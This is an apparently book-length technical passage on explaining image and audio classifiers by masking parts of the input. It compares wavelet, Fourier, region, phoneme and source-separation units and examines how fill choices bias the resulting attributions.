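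### Waves and ripples

The units described so far are all regions of a picture, but a texture or a colour cast can extend across the whole picture. Fourier components suit such properties. Each is a wave of light and dark stripes that crosses the entire picture, with its own spacing, direction, strength and starting point. Any digital picture is an exact sum of such waves. Widely spaced stripes represent broad areas of light and shade, and closely spaced stripes represent fine detail. An analyst can remove one wave by setting its strength to zero and adding up the rest.

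A wavelet is a short ripple confined to one part of the picture, so it has both a position and a size, or scale. In a row of four pixels with brightness 8, 6, 2 and 4, the first pair averages 7 and the second averages 3. The fine detail is how far each pixel lies from its pair's average, which is +1, −1, −1 and +1. The coarse detail is how far each pair's average lies from the overall average of 5, which is +2 and −2. Removing the fine detail leaves 7, 7, 3, 3, which keeps the edge in the middle. Removing the coarse detail instead leaves 6, 4, 4, 6, which loses the edge but keeps the small variations. For a whole picture, a wavelet transform repeats this at several scales and separates horizontal, vertical and diagonal detail. The resulting numbers are called coefficients.

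CartoonX, by Kolek and colleagues, searches for a small set of wavelet coefficients that preserves the network's output. It gives each coefficient a weight between 0 and 1 and mixes in random noise where the weight is low. It adjusts the weights to minimise the change in the output plus a penalty on the sum of the weights. Converting the weights back into a picture gives a simplified image with smooth areas and sharp edges.

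*Assessment of the Reliablity of a Model's Decision* (Kasmi, Dubus and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Wavelet Scale Attribution Method (WCAM), which measures influence by masking an image's wavelet coefficients. It lays a 28 by 28 grid over the coefficients, masks random combinations of cells and rebuilds an image from each result. A cell's score is the share of the variation in the output that involves that cell, alone or with others. In a photograph of a fox, the two areas that mattered were an ear and a hind leg. For the ear, the network used both the fur, at a scale of 1 to 2 pixels, and the shape, at 2 to 4 pixels. For the leg, it used only the overall shape, at 4 to 8 pixels. An ordinary attribution map would have highlighted both areas without separating fur from shape.

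WCAM needs 786 runs of the network for every random sample it draws. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues, 2025) presents a newer and much faster method, the Wavelet Attribution Method. It uses a single backward pass through the network to calculate how quickly the class score would change if each coefficient changed slightly. In a picture of an elephant, the trunk and ears mattered at several scales, from fine texture to coarse edges. The same calculation works for sound and three-dimensional scans. However, it requires access to the inside of the network, and a rate for tiny changes may not predict the effect of removing a coefficient altogether. One version therefore averages the rates over a series of steps from a blank input to the actual one.

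### How few waves does a network need?

Networks can often give the same answer when an image keeps very few of its Fourier components. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied ViT-B/32 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet's validation images in *Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution for Diverse Modalities and Models*. Their method alters an image to bring the network's output closer to a target answer, then compares each Fourier component before and after the change. A component's score is its original strength plus twice the amount by which the alteration strengthened it.

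The researchers then removed the lowest-scoring waves from the original pictures and checked whether the network's top answer stayed the same. ViT-B/32 needed about 4% of the waves to keep its answer for 80% of the pictures, and ResNet-50 needed 15%. For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, 4% is about 6,000 waves. The experiment counted all unchanged answers, including wrong ones, although the paper's introduction describes 4% as enough to classify 80% of pictures correctly.

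Chockler and colleagues found that 3% to 5% of an image's pixels were enough on average, although they used a different search, so the 4% figure does not show that waves are better units than pixels. The 4% figure also depends partly on the photographs, which tend to concentrate their strength in relatively few waves. On a collection of small pictures, Liu and colleagues obtained a faithfulness score of 6.59 for ResNet-18 with their method and 6.34 by ranking waves by strength.

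They also argue that waves are easier to remove cleanly, because a wave with zero strength is absent, whereas a blacked-out pixel still has a colour. Removal is then mathematically well defined, but a picture that has lost 96% of its waves may still be out of distribution for the network.

Scoring the wave components of an image can reveal a cue that has no outline, such as a background color. ViT-B/32 mistook a photograph of a kite, a bird of prey, for a bustard. Removing the 15 top-scoring components, which on their own looked like a yellow background, corrected the answer. In ImageNet, bustards often appear against yellow backgrounds and kites against blue sky, so Liu and colleagues infer that the background misled the network. They chose this example because correcting it required removing so few components. Across all misclassified pictures, removing the top-scoring components, up to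 0.1% of the total, corrected 25% to 28% of the errors, about as many as removing the strongest components did.

### Matching the unit to the question

| Question | Unit to try first | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Did the network use the background instead of the object? | The object and the whole background, outlined by a segmentation model | Shadows and reflections that end up on the wrong side |
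| Did it use texture or shape? | Wavelet coefficients grouped by scale | Distant objects, whose shapes are also fine detail |
| Which part of the body influenced a diagnosis? | Organs or atlas regions | Signs of disease that are small or cross a boundary |
| Where within an organ was the evidence? | Small blocks split along organ boundaries | The large number of units to test |

The background should be a single unit, because covering one patch of grass may not change the network's output while the rest of the lawn is visible. For medical images, it makes sense to have a specialist help choose the regions. *LIMEcraft* reports that automatic segmentation does worse than expert-assisted segmentation when features are noisy or partly covered.

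One sign of a badly chosen region is that it ranks high for two unrelated classes. Knab and colleagues use a photograph of a dog with a guitar, for which a network gave probabilities of 0.31 for "acoustic guitar" and 0.24 for "golden retriever". If one region contained both the dog's paw and part of the guitar, covering it could lower both scores. The analyst should split such a region along the visible boundary and test the parts separately.

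When a cue is spread over many regions, each region may have a low score even though covering several neighbours together changes the answer. Merging the neighbours and repeating the test will show whether this is the case. Rankings that change from run to run are another sign that the regions may be too small. When Telnoff and colleagues repeated LIME on the same documents, the correlation between rankings was 0.93 with text boxes alone. When they also divided the rest of the page into a grid, the correlation was 0.84 with a 4 by 4 grid and 0.62 with a 30 by 10 grid.

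The best region size also depends on the network. In *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ranked 64 regions per picture, starting the search either from coarse groups of regions or from a set of individual ones. They then revealed the regions in order of rank and averaged the network's confidence across these steps. Starting from coarse groups scored higher on one network (0.704 against 0.685), while starting from individual regions scored slightly higher on another (0.848 against 0.839). Trying at least two region sizes is therefore worthwhile with an unfamiliar network.

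## Choosing what to change in a sound or speech recording

A spectrogram looks like a picture, and many networks that classify sound are based on image networks. An analyst can therefore divide a spectrogram into patches or superpixels and mask them one at a time, as with a photograph. However, these pieces often don't correspond to anything a listener could name, because sounds combine differently from objects in a scene.

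### How sound differs from a picture

An object in a photograph hides whatever is behind it, so a pixel usually belongs to one object. Sounds add together, so when a singer and a piano perform at once, both contribute to the same samples and often to the same spectrogram cells. Silencing one of those shared cells removes part of each sound. A single source can also occupy several separate parts of a spectrogram. A piano string tuned to 220 hertz also vibrates at 440, 660 and higher multiples, so one note appears as a stack of thin lines, and other instruments may fill the gaps. Haunschmid, Manilow and Widmer (2020), in *Towards Musically Meaningful Explanations Using Source Separation*, give both properties as reasons not to divide spectrograms the way one would divide images.

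The two axes of a spectrogram also mean different things. A dog is still a dog if it moves up or across a photograph. McLoughlin, Pham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Spectrogram features for audio and speech analysis* that moving a pattern along the time axis only makes the sound earlier or later, but moving it far along the frequency axis can turn it into a different sound. Enlarging a pattern makes the sound longer and changes its range of frequencies. They see no physical justification for cutting a spectrogram into patches of random size and position, except for slices of time that include every frequency.

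A vowel has several bands of strong energy, called formants, which come from resonances in the throat and mouth, and the first two largely determine which vowel a listener hears. An "s" is a hiss, mostly above 4,000 hertz, and a "t" is a brief closure followed by a burst. A vowel's formants also shift as the mouth moves towards the next consonant, so part of the evidence for a consonant lies inside the neighbouring vowel, and a unit that covers only the consonant will miss it.

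### Slices of time

The simplest unit to change is a short stretch of the recording with all its frequencies, called a frame. *Explanations for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2023) uses frames in place of image segments to explain three speech recognisers with LIME and two other methods. A transcript can change in many ways, so the analyst also has to decide what counts as a change. One strict version of the test counts any difference in the words.

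Wu, Bell and Rajan (2023), in *Can We Trust Explainable AI Methods on ASR?*, tested whether silencing slices of a recording identifies the right moment. They explained the output of a recogniser that produces phonemes, the categories of sound that distinguish one word from another, such as "b" and "p". Their recordings came from TIMIT, a collection in which 630 speakers read the same sentence and linguists have marked where each phoneme begins and ends. They silenced random slices within a window that moved along the recording, noted whether a given phoneme remained in the output, and fitted LIME's formula to the results.

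With slices of 70 milliseconds, the top-ranked slice overlapped the linguists' segment for 86% of phonemes, and at least one of the top three did for 96%. When the linguists' segments were the units, the figures were 49% and 76%. The comparison favours slices, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, because nearly 40% of the linguists' segments overlapped more than one slice, and any overlapping slice counted as a success. An explanation also passed the test only if it pointed to the moment when the speaker uttered the phoneme. If the recogniser had inferred a phoneme from its neighbours, a correct explanation would have failed.

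A time slice cannot separate sounds that occur together, such as a voice and a barking dog. A long slice may contain several phonemes, while silencing a very short slice of a vowel may have no effect because the rest is still audible. The silence itself can also affect the network's output because it breaks the continuity of speech.

### Clusters of energy

Testing single spectrogram cells would separate frequencies, but each second of speech contains thousands of cells. *SPES* (Fucci, Gaido and colleagues, 2024) groups the cells by energy. It explains networks that transcribe or translate speech one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Each new token depends on the recording and on the tokens already written, so the method scores the influence of both.

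1. SLIC, the procedure that makes superpixels, groups neighbouring cells with similar energy. It does this at three scales, with 400, 500 and 600 clusters for each second of audio. The number stops growing at 7.5 seconds for transcription and 5 seconds for translation, because more clusters would require more tests.
2. In each of 20,000 rounds, the program hides every cluster with a probability of one half. It sets the hidden cells to zero, which in these normalised spectrograms stands for average energy and not for silence.
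3. For each token in the output, the program compares the network's probabilities for all possible tokens before and after the change. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q), where p is a token's original probability and q its new one. It is zero if nothing has changed.
4. The score of a cell is the average divergence over the rounds in which the cell was hidden.
5. In another 2,000 rounds, the program blanks out earlier tokens at random and scores them in the same way. It then puts both sets of scores on a common scale.

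To test the scores, Fucci and colleagues removed the highest-scoring cells in steps of 5% and tracked the errors in the transcripts. The area under the error curve, which is higher for better explanations, was 92.5 with clusters, 90.7 with a regular grid and 71.4 with single cells. Grouping cells mattered far more than following the contours of the sound. The result for single cells is low partly because 20,000 rounds are too few for so many units. When the researchers changed step 3 to track only the probability of the chosen token, the area fell to 87.4.

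The scores for earlier tokens show when the audio hardly matters. The network often wrote a closing bracket because of the opening one, and a question mark because of an earlier "what". An explanation that covered only the recording would still have had to rank parts of the audio for these tokens.

A cluster can still mix two sources with similar energy at neighbouring frequencies, and most people cannot read a spectrogram. The tests are also slow. A faster option is to use the network's cross-attention weights, which control how much each moment of the encoded audio contributes as the network writes a token. In *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models*, Papi, Fucci and colleagues (2025) compared these weights with maps from SPES and found that the weights captured only about half of the input's relevance.

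*Listening with Attention* (Ranjan, Grover and colleagues, 2026) improves on raw attention weights by combining them across layers, favouring the more focused ones and checking how much each layer affects the output. On the speech recogniser Whisper, this method scored 0.45 in a deletion test where lower is better, compared with 0.58 for raw attention and 0.60 for silencing stretches of audio. It ranks only moments in time, so it cannot show which frequencies mattered.

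### Comparing clusters with phonetics

Phoneticians know which features of each speech sound help people to recognise it. In *Echoes of Phonetics*, Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2025) used SPES to test whether a modern recogniser depends on the same features. They trained a network with 113 million weights and ran it on 3,150 TIMIT recordings (450 sentences, each read by seven speakers). They analysed the 2,191 recordings that it transcribed without error and kept the top-scoring 3% of cells in each map. Then they checked how often those cells included the frequency of a known cue.

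| Cue | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| First formant, average of 11 vowels | 71% | 65% |
| Second formant | 74% | 72% |
| Third formant | 47% | 47% |
| Fourth formant | 29% | 29% |
| Strongest frequency in "sh" | 76% | 75% |
| Strongest frequency in "f" | 20% | 8% |
| Strongest frequency in the burst of "t" | 73% | 79% |
| Strongest frequency in the burst of "p" | 22% | 22% |

The network depended most on the first two formants, as human listeners do. High-scoring cells also covered nearly the whole duration of most vowels, and in consonants such as "t" they covered the burst more than the closure before it. The energy of an "f" is spread over many frequencies without a clear peak, so a measure that looks for a peak gives low figures even if the network uses the sound. Since the researchers left out every recording in which the network made an error, the results may not hold for such speech.

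### Words and phonemes

Words are easier to interpret than clusters. Forced alignment software matches a transcript to a recording and estimates when each word or phoneme starts and ends. Pastor, Koudounas and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Speech Classification Models via Word-Level Audio Segments and Paralinguistic Features*, use these times to silence one word at a time. They score each word by how much silencing it lowers the model's predicted probability of a class.

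They applied this to a network that turns spoken commands into an action, an object and a location. For "Turn up the bedroom heat", it correctly answered "increase", "heat" and "bedroom". The scores were as follows:

| Answer | Turn | up | the | bedroom | heat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increase | 0.250 | 0.545 | 0.260 | 0.139 | 0.021 |
| Heat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.014 | 0.550 |
| Bedroom | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.087 | 0.997 | 0.323 |

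Each answer depended most on the word one would expect, but "the" scored slightly higher than "turn" for the answer "increase". The network may have used the rhythm of the phrase, the estimated boundary may have cut into "up", or the sudden silence may have disturbed the network. Word scores alone cannot distinguish these possibilities.

A word keeps roughly the same meaning from one recording to the next, unlike a pixel position, so averages over a dataset are informative. Pastor and colleagues found that "pause" contributed to the correct action "deactivate" but also, wrongly, to "decrease". When they silenced the highest-scoring words in each command step by step, the probability of the chosen action fell by 0.62 on average, compared with 0.29 when they ranked the words at random.

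Phonemes suit questions about how someone speaks. In *Why Do You Say It Like That?*, Taylor, Panariello and colleagues (2026) studied a network that separates genuine speech from deepfakes, using 680,774 recordings from 737 speakers and 16 kinds of attack. The network's error rate was 8.5% at the setting where it accepts fakes as often as it rejects genuine speech. They used Grad-CAM, which weights the activations in a late layer by how quickly the class score would change with them, to calculate how strongly each moment of a recording supported the answers "genuine" and "fake". They then used software to transcribe and align the speech, and averaged the scores within each phoneme and pause.

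The importance of a phoneme depended on the attack, and no single phoneme revealed the fakes. This dependence was strongest for the vowel in "go", where the kind of attack explained 13.5% of the variation in the "fake" scores. Pauses and other non-speech received between 7% and 25% of the total score, depending on the attack. The strongest support for "genuine" tended to lie 10 to 15 milliseconds from a boundary between sounds, whereas the strongest support for "fake" lay further inside the sounds, 37 to 56 milliseconds from a boundary. Taylor and colleagues infer that the network used transitions to recognise natural speech and steadier stretches to recognise fakes.

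The phonemes here only group scores from an existing map, as the brain atlas did for scans. Nobody silenced a phoneme to see whether the network's answer changed. Taylor and her co-authors note that Grad-CAM does not establish causes, and that errors in the transcript or alignment can move a score to the wrong phoneme, especially in badly distorted speech.

Dividing a recording into words or phonemes does not separate speech from overlapping sounds, such as traffic. It also does not separate what a person said from their voice. If silencing the word "heat" changes an emotion classifier's answer, the cause could be the word or an angry tone.

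### Separated sources and learned masks

Source separation software estimates the individual sounds in a mixed recording, such as the voice, drums and bass in a song. *audioLIME* (Haunschmid, Manilow and Widmer, 2020) splits a recording into C estimated sources and cuts each into τ stretches of time, which gives C × τ units. It mixes different selections of units back together, runs the classifier on each mix and fits LIME's formula to the outputs. An analyst can then listen to the units with the highest scores. For a song that one network tagged "female vocalist", the top three units were stretches of a woman's singing.

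The same researchers tested the method on a classifier with a known fault. They trained a network to tell guitar music from piano music, using recordings in which drums always accompanied guitars and never pianos. Its accuracy was 99.9% on new recordings with the same pattern, but 12.6% when the drums accompanied the pianos instead. For the piano recordings that it called "guitar", audioLIME ranked the drums first at least 99% of the time, both with several separation programs and with the original instrument tracks. Because there were at most six sources and the recordings were not divided in time, the researchers could test every combination of sources, so the scores did not depend on random sampling.

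Drums are easy to separate because separation programs are designed to extract them. Haunschmid and colleagues note that these programs handle a limited number of source types and can add artefacts. A cue the program doesn't separate, such as a faint hum from the recording equipment, will end up inside another unit. A high score for the drums also doesn't show whether their rhythm, loudness or tone mattered.

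Another way to produce an explanation that people can hear is to train a second network to select parts of the spectrogram. Paissan, Ravanelli and Subakan (2024), in *Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers*, call their version L-MAC. The second network receives activations from the classifier and outputs a mask M, which marks each cell of the spectrogram X as kept or removed. Training minimises

a · L(f(M ⊙ X), y) − b · L(f((1 − M) ⊙ X), y) + R(M).

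Here f is the classifier, y is its original answer, and ⊙ multiplies cell by cell. L is a loss that is small when the classifier is confident in y, so the first term rewards masks that keep the evidence for y, and the second rewards masks that leave none of it in the rest of the spectrogram. R penalises large masks, and a and b set the balance between the terms. The spectrogram lacks phase, the timing of each wave, so the program combines the masked spectrogram with the phase of the original recording to produce sound.

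Paissan and colleagues tested L-MAC on recordings of 50 kinds of everyday sound. Playing the classifier only the selected part raised its confidence in its original answer for 36% of recordings, compared with 8.5% for the next best method. The classifier's top answer stayed the same for only 42% of recordings when it heard just the selected part, though this was also the best result in the comparison. *Listenable Maps for Zero-Shot Audio Classifiers* (2024) extends the approach to classifiers that compare a recording with written labels.

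A user may thus hear a convincing bark in the explanation for "dog" even though the classifier would give that excerpt another label. Shoda, Louhi Kasahara and colleagues (2026), in *AnomSep*, raise this objection to L-MAC and avoid the problem in their own system, which detects unusual sounds for security staff. The system first separates the unusual sound from the background and then calculates its alarm score from the energy of the separated sound, so staff can play exactly what produced the score. This approach requires building the detector around the explanation, so it cannot explain an existing classifier.

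### Pitch, speaking rate and noise

Some properties of a recording have no place of their own in it. Pitch and speaking rate run through the whole utterance, so an analyst has to change the recording as a whole. Pastor and her co-authors make a series of graded changes to one property and measure

r(p) = f(y = k | x) − (1/n) Σ f(y = k | x̃ᵢ).

The first term is the probability of class k for the original recording x. The second is the average probability of class k over n versions of x, x̃₁ to x̃ₙ, in which property p has changed by different amounts.

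Suppose, using invented numbers, that a network gives the action "increase" a probability of 0.90. The analyst speeds up the command in four steps, and the probability becomes 0.88, 0.80, 0.50 and 0.22. The average is 0.60, so the score for faster speech is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30. A fifth, even faster version with a probability of 0.05 would lower the average to 0.49 and raise the score to 0.41. The score therefore depends on the range of changes, which a report should state. The individual probabilities are also worth reporting, since here they show that the probability drops sharply only after larger increases in speed. Slower and faster speech need separate scores, because opposite effects would otherwise cancel out.

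For "Turn up the bedroom heat", added noise scored 0.97 for the location and 0.86 for the object. Added echo scored 0.74 for the action and 0 for the object. Raising or lowering the pitch barely mattered, with scores of at most 0.02. Across the whole dataset, the average scores for the three parts of the command were between 0.35 and 0.69 for noise and at most 0.04 for pitch.

A high score for noise shows that the network would fail if someone added noise, not that noise in the original recording led to the answer. Pitch is different because every voice already has a pitch, which the analyst replaces rather than adds. These scores cannot show where in the recording a property mattered. Software that changes one property of a voice may also alter others.

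### Why one word and not another

A network that translates "I am curious" into Italian must output either *curiosa*, for a female speaker, or *curioso*, for a male speaker. An ordinary explanation of *curiosa* mostly highlights the sounds of "curious", which the network needs for either form. A contrastive explanation is meant to show why the network wrote one word, the target, rather than a particular alternative, the foil. *The Unheard Alternative* (Conti, Fucci et al., 2025) adapts SPES to produce contrastive explanations.

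They first had to turn token probabilities into word probabilities. To do this, they multiplied the probabilities of a word's tokens together, then multiplied the result by the probability that the word ends there, meaning that the next token starts a new word or is a punctuation mark. The last step is needed because the same tokens may begin a longer word. For example, the Italian *professore* (a male professor) is also the beginning of *professoressa* (a female professor). With invented numbers, if the tokens of *professore* have a joint probability of 0.40 and the probability that the word ends there is 0.25, the complete word has a probability of 0.10.

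The next step is to compare the two words. If p(t) and p(f) are the probabilities of the target and the foil, and p̃ marks the probabilities after hiding part of the recording, the score is

S = p(t) / [p(t) + p(f)] − p̃(t) / [p̃(t) + p̃(f)].

A common alternative is to subtract the foil's drop in probability from the target's, but this can mislead. In another invented example, suppose *curiosa* starts with a probability of 0.60 and *curioso* with 0.01.

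| Hidden region | New p(*curiosa*) | New p(*curioso*) | Difference in falls | Score S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sounds that identify "curious" | 0.06 | 0.001 | 0.53 | 0 |
| A cue to the speaker's gender | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.32 |

The difference ranks the sounds of the word first, although hiding them does not affect the balance between the two forms. S gives those sounds zero and picks out the gender cue. In translations from English into French, maps based on the difference correlated at 0.93 with ordinary explanations, and maps based on S at 0.33. When Conti and colleagues hid the 2% of the spectrogram that the difference ranked highest, fewer than 20% of the translations still contained either form. When they used S instead, more than 30% of the translations still contained one of the forms even after they hid 20% of the spectrogram.

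### Gender cues in speech translation

In *Voice, Bias, and Coreference*, Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025) used this method to study how networks choose gendered words for a speaker when translating from English into Spanish, French and Italian. They examined between 309 and 453 words per language and network. One network chose the correct form for 77% to 81% of feminine words, depending on the language, while networks of a second design did so for 39% to 50%. For each word, they hid between 1% and 20% of the spectrogram, starting with the highest-scoring cells. This flipped the predicted gender in 37% to 47% of examples, and they based their main analysis on those examples.

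The highest scores lay between 350 and 2,500 hertz, the range of the first two formants. Formants identify vowels, but their frequencies also tend to differ between men and women. Earlier researchers had assumed that such networks infer gender from pitch, which lies between 80 and 350 hertz. Pitch may still play a role, since the hidden cells included at least part of its range in 99.9% of the flipped examples.

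The cue was often in the word "I". In the more accurate network, "I" had the highest score in 36% to 46% of the flipped examples, compared with 25% to 33% of all examples. Including words such as "my" and "me" raised the share of flipped examples to between 43% and 54%. The English "I" has no grammatical gender, but it refers to the speaker. The network apparently linked the gendered word to "I" and used the sound of the voice there. In the less accurate networks, words referring to the speaker had the highest score in only 15% to 20% of the flipped examples.

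In the more accurate network, feminine forms flipped in 52% to 67% of cases and masculine forms in only 19% to 25%. The part of the network that writes the translation favours masculine forms when it receives no audio, so masculine forms may depend little on the voice. Hiding any large part of the voice could also push the network back towards this default, so a flip from feminine to masculine is weaker evidence for a specific cue than a flip from masculine to feminine.

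Conti and colleagues expect that disguising the pitch of a voice would not be enough to stop a translation system from inferring the speaker's gender, because the formants would still carry that information.

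## Choosing what to put in its place

Most networks need a value for every pixel of an image or every cell of a spectrogram. An analyst who removes a dog from a picture or a word from a recording must therefore replace it with a fill, such as a black patch, silence or plausible background. The influence score then combines the effect of removing the dog or word with the effect of adding the fill.

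### When the fill changes the answer

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out patches of 16 by 16 pixels in ImageNet photographs and recorded the predictions of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an unbroken grid of pixels. The predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". The network mislabelled a photograph of a flatworm whether the researchers covered the most important patches, the least important ones or a random selection. Once they had covered a quarter of a picture, the predictions had little to do with what remained in view. A photograph dotted with black squares looks something like a crossword, so the network was apparently responding to the squares.

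Jain and colleagues call this missingness bias, a systematic distortion of a model's predictions caused by the fill rather than the loss of the removed content. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) gives a medical example. A network correctly answered "tumour" for a brain scan, but its answer changed to "healthy" when the researchers blacked out irrelevant parts of the scan and left the tumour in view. An influence score based on this comparison would wrongly credit the diagnosis to the irrelevant tissue.

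To measure the bias, an analyst uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as SPES does, to compare how often the network predicts each class on altered and on clean inputs:

missingness bias = D_KL( average of Class(f(x′)) ‖ average of Class(f(x)) ) = Σ p′ₖ log(p′ₖ / pₖ).

Here x is a clean input, and x′ is the same input after a program has replaced some of its units, each with the same fixed probability. Class(f(x)) is a list with a 1 for the predicted class and a 0 for every other class, so its average over many inputs gives the share of inputs, pₖ, that the network puts in each class k. The shares for altered inputs are p′ₖ. Suppose a network classifies half of all clean scans as "tumour" and half as "healthy", but classifies 20% of the altered scans as "tumour" and 80% as "healthy". The bias is 0.2 log(0.2/0.5) + 0.8 log(0.8/0.5) = 0.19.

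The formula uses only the overall share of each answer, so a network that shuffled its answers among the masked scans at random would have a bias of 0. A high bias could also come from a faultless network, because "healthy" becomes a reasonable answer once the fill covers the tumour. Sridhar and colleagues checked for this by not masking the central patches, where tumours are most likely to be, and the shift towards "healthy" persisted.

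### Colours, noise and a custom blank

Filling the region with a constant colour, such as black, grey or the dataset's average colour, takes the least computation because it needs no second model and only one run of the network per test. Blurring the region or adding noise takes little more. However, *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) points out that any fill is itself a valid input. For example, the network receives the same numbers for a blacked-out patch as for the fur of a black cat.

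The fill colour can determine which regions appear most important. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on the same photographs with eight fill colours and compared the top regions for all 28 pairs of colours. For ResNet-50, explanations made with different colours agreed little more than random ones would.

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) looked for a better choice among 11 fills, including single colours, noise, local averages, shuffled pixels and pictures that keep only some of their frequencies. They wanted a fill that removes information but keeps the picture close to the training data. They measured the first property by how far the class scores fell, and the second by comparing the network's activations for the altered picture with those for the nearest training picture. No fill did well on both. The fills that removed more information also moved the picture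 further from the training data. For most of the fills, the network confidently predicted a class even when the picture consisted entirely of fill.

Picard and colleagues then made a blank picture for each network. They took waves with the average strengths found in the dataset and shifted them until the activations entering the network's last layer were as close to zero as possible. The resulting pictures balanced the two properties better than the other fills did. Each blank has to be computed only once, but computing it requires access to the network's internals, and the search may not find the best picture. The blanks also look very different from one network to another, so comparing two networks would mean using a different fill for each.

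### Content from other pictures

An analyst can avoid choosing a colour by filling the region with the same region from other photographs, running the network on each result and averaging the outputs. This applies the random draw of Datta and colleagues to a group of pixels. It takes many runs per region, and *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* describes one early version as extremely slow and only marginally better than a fixed fill. The copied pieces also rarely match their new surroundings. In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) spliced pixels from some handwritten digits into another and got highly unrealistic images.

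Generative inpainting avoids mismatched pieces by using a second model, trained to generate images, to fill the gap so that it matches its surroundings. The analyst has to obtain this model and run it for every altered image.

Realistic inpainting can hide the fault an analyst is looking for. Picard and colleagues use the well-known example of a network that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If the analyst removes the snow, the inpainting model fills the gap with more snow to match the rest of the scene, so the network's answer stays the same and the snow appears not to matter. If the analyst removes the dog, the model fills that gap with snow too, which adds to the evidence the network relies on. Inpainting therefore works best when the network ignores the background, and the analyst usually doesn't know whether it does. It is better suited to erasing a named object, where the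 background is supposed to stay.

### Networks that accept missing patches

Another remedy is to change the network so that gaps no longer surprise it. Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on photographs with half of the patches blacked out at random. The retrained network kept its answers much better when they later covered parts of a picture. Retraining requires the training data, the network's weights and a good deal of computing. The explanation also describes the retrained network, which may use different evidence from the one already in service. (Researchers also retrain networks to test explanations, which is a separate use.)

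Vision transformers can do without a fill. Each patch's token includes its position, so a program can leave out the tokens for the region being removed. When Jain and colleagues did this with a small transformer, ViT-S, the model kept its original prediction even after losing large parts of the image. When the prediction changed, the new class was usually related to the old one.

Jain and colleagues also checked whether this improved LIME. For each network, they removed the top regions according to four rankings: the explanation for that network, the explanation for a copy trained from a different random start, the explanation for the other type of network, and a random ranking. ResNet-50's answer changed at about the same rate with all four, so its explanation was no better than chance on this test. The transformer's answer changed fastest when the regions were removed according to its own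 explanation.

Transformers cope fairly well even with ordinary black patches. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian, 2023) cites work in which they kept up to 60% accuracy on ImageNet with 80% of the picture blacked out. But leaving out patches does not always remove the bias. When Sridhar and colleagues modified a larger transformer to ignore covered patches of chest X-rays, the bias fell only from 0.170 to 0.150. On two collections of medical records, a program with built-in support for missing values had more bias when it used that support than when average values filled the gaps.

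### Correcting the output instead

Sridhar and colleagues propose to leave both the fill and the network alone and correct the class scores afterwards. Their method, MCal, takes the list of scores z that the network gives for a masked input and computes

R(z) = Wz + b,

where W is a table of weights and b a list of constants. If masking lowered the "tumour" score by 2 in every scan, for example, b could simply add 2 back. W handles cases in which the size of the error depends on the scores themselves.

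To find W and b, a program masks many inputs at random and minimises the average of

CrossEntropy[ R(f(x′)), Class(f(x)) ].

This quantity is low when the corrected scores for the masked input x′ give a high probability to the class that the network chose for the clean input x. With m classes there are m² + m numbers to fit, or 20 for a brain-scan dataset with four classes. The search can't get stuck in a false minimum because there are none, and fitting took at most five seconds. Since the bias grows with the amount of masking, Sridhar and colleagues recommend fitting a separate correction for each masking level, such as 10% or 20% of the input.

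They tested MCal on eight medical datasets of images, exam questions and patient records. On chest X-rays, the average bias was as follows:

| Remedy | Missingness bias |
|---|---|
| None (black patches) | 0.170 |
| Transformer that ignores covered patches | 0.150 |
| Average colour as the fill | 0.097 |
| Retraining on masked X-rays | 0.027 |
| MCal | 0.009 |

Retraining did best on brain scans, with a bias of 0.0007. MCal also improved the explanations of those scans. When the researchers kept only the regions that LIME or SHAP (a program for estimating Shapley values) ranked highest, the corrected network lost less confidence than the uncorrected one.

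The comparison with retraining favours MCal, because MCal had a separate correction for each level of masking while a single retrained network had to handle them all. With a single correction for all levels, MCal usually did worse than retraining. Its training objective also rewards a correction for restoring the answer "tumour" even when the mask covers the tumour, since W and b receive only the scores and can't take account of what is still visible. So a low bias after correction doesn't guarantee that the remaining differences between masked images reflect the evidence in them.

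MCal needs the network's scores, but some commercial systems provide only the final answer. It can also overfit when there are many classes. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, a full correction would require fitting just over a million numbers.

### Three fills for sound

Most of this research concerns pictures, but García-Peguinho, Kelly and colleagues (2026) carried out a large study of fills for sound in *Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition*. They ran three classifiers on 1,100 clips, 50 from each of 22 classes such as dogs, rain, speech and bagpipes. Each classifier gives a confidence for each of 527 kinds of sound. One is a transformer called AST, and the other two are versions of a network called PANNs. AST and one version of PANNs were trained with SpecAugment, which fills random strips of the spectrogram with zeros during training.

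The three fills worked as follows:

- Zeros removed all the energy from a region.
- The mean fill held each frequency at its average strength over the clip.
- The noise fill gave each frequency a random strength, scaled to that average.

García-Peguinho and colleagues first filled the entire spectrogram. A neutral fill should therefore have left the classifier with nothing to recognise. The table gives the leading class in each case and its mean confidence.

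| Fill | AST | PANNs without SpecAugment | PANNs with SpecAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | Silence, 0.61 | Silence, 0.33 | Music, 0.19 |
| Mean | Mains hum, 0.69 | Buzzer, 0.22 | Sine wave, 0.51 |
| Noise | White noise, 0.47 | White noise, 0.34 | Static, 0.23 |

None of the fills was neutral. Most of the labels the classifiers gave them are sensible, since a recording of zeros is silent and a set of steady frequencies hums, and the classifiers have learned to recognize both silence and hum as sounds. The study's formal standard for neutrality is very strict, requiring a confidence of exactly 0.5 in all 527 classes, but the fills would also fail a looser one.

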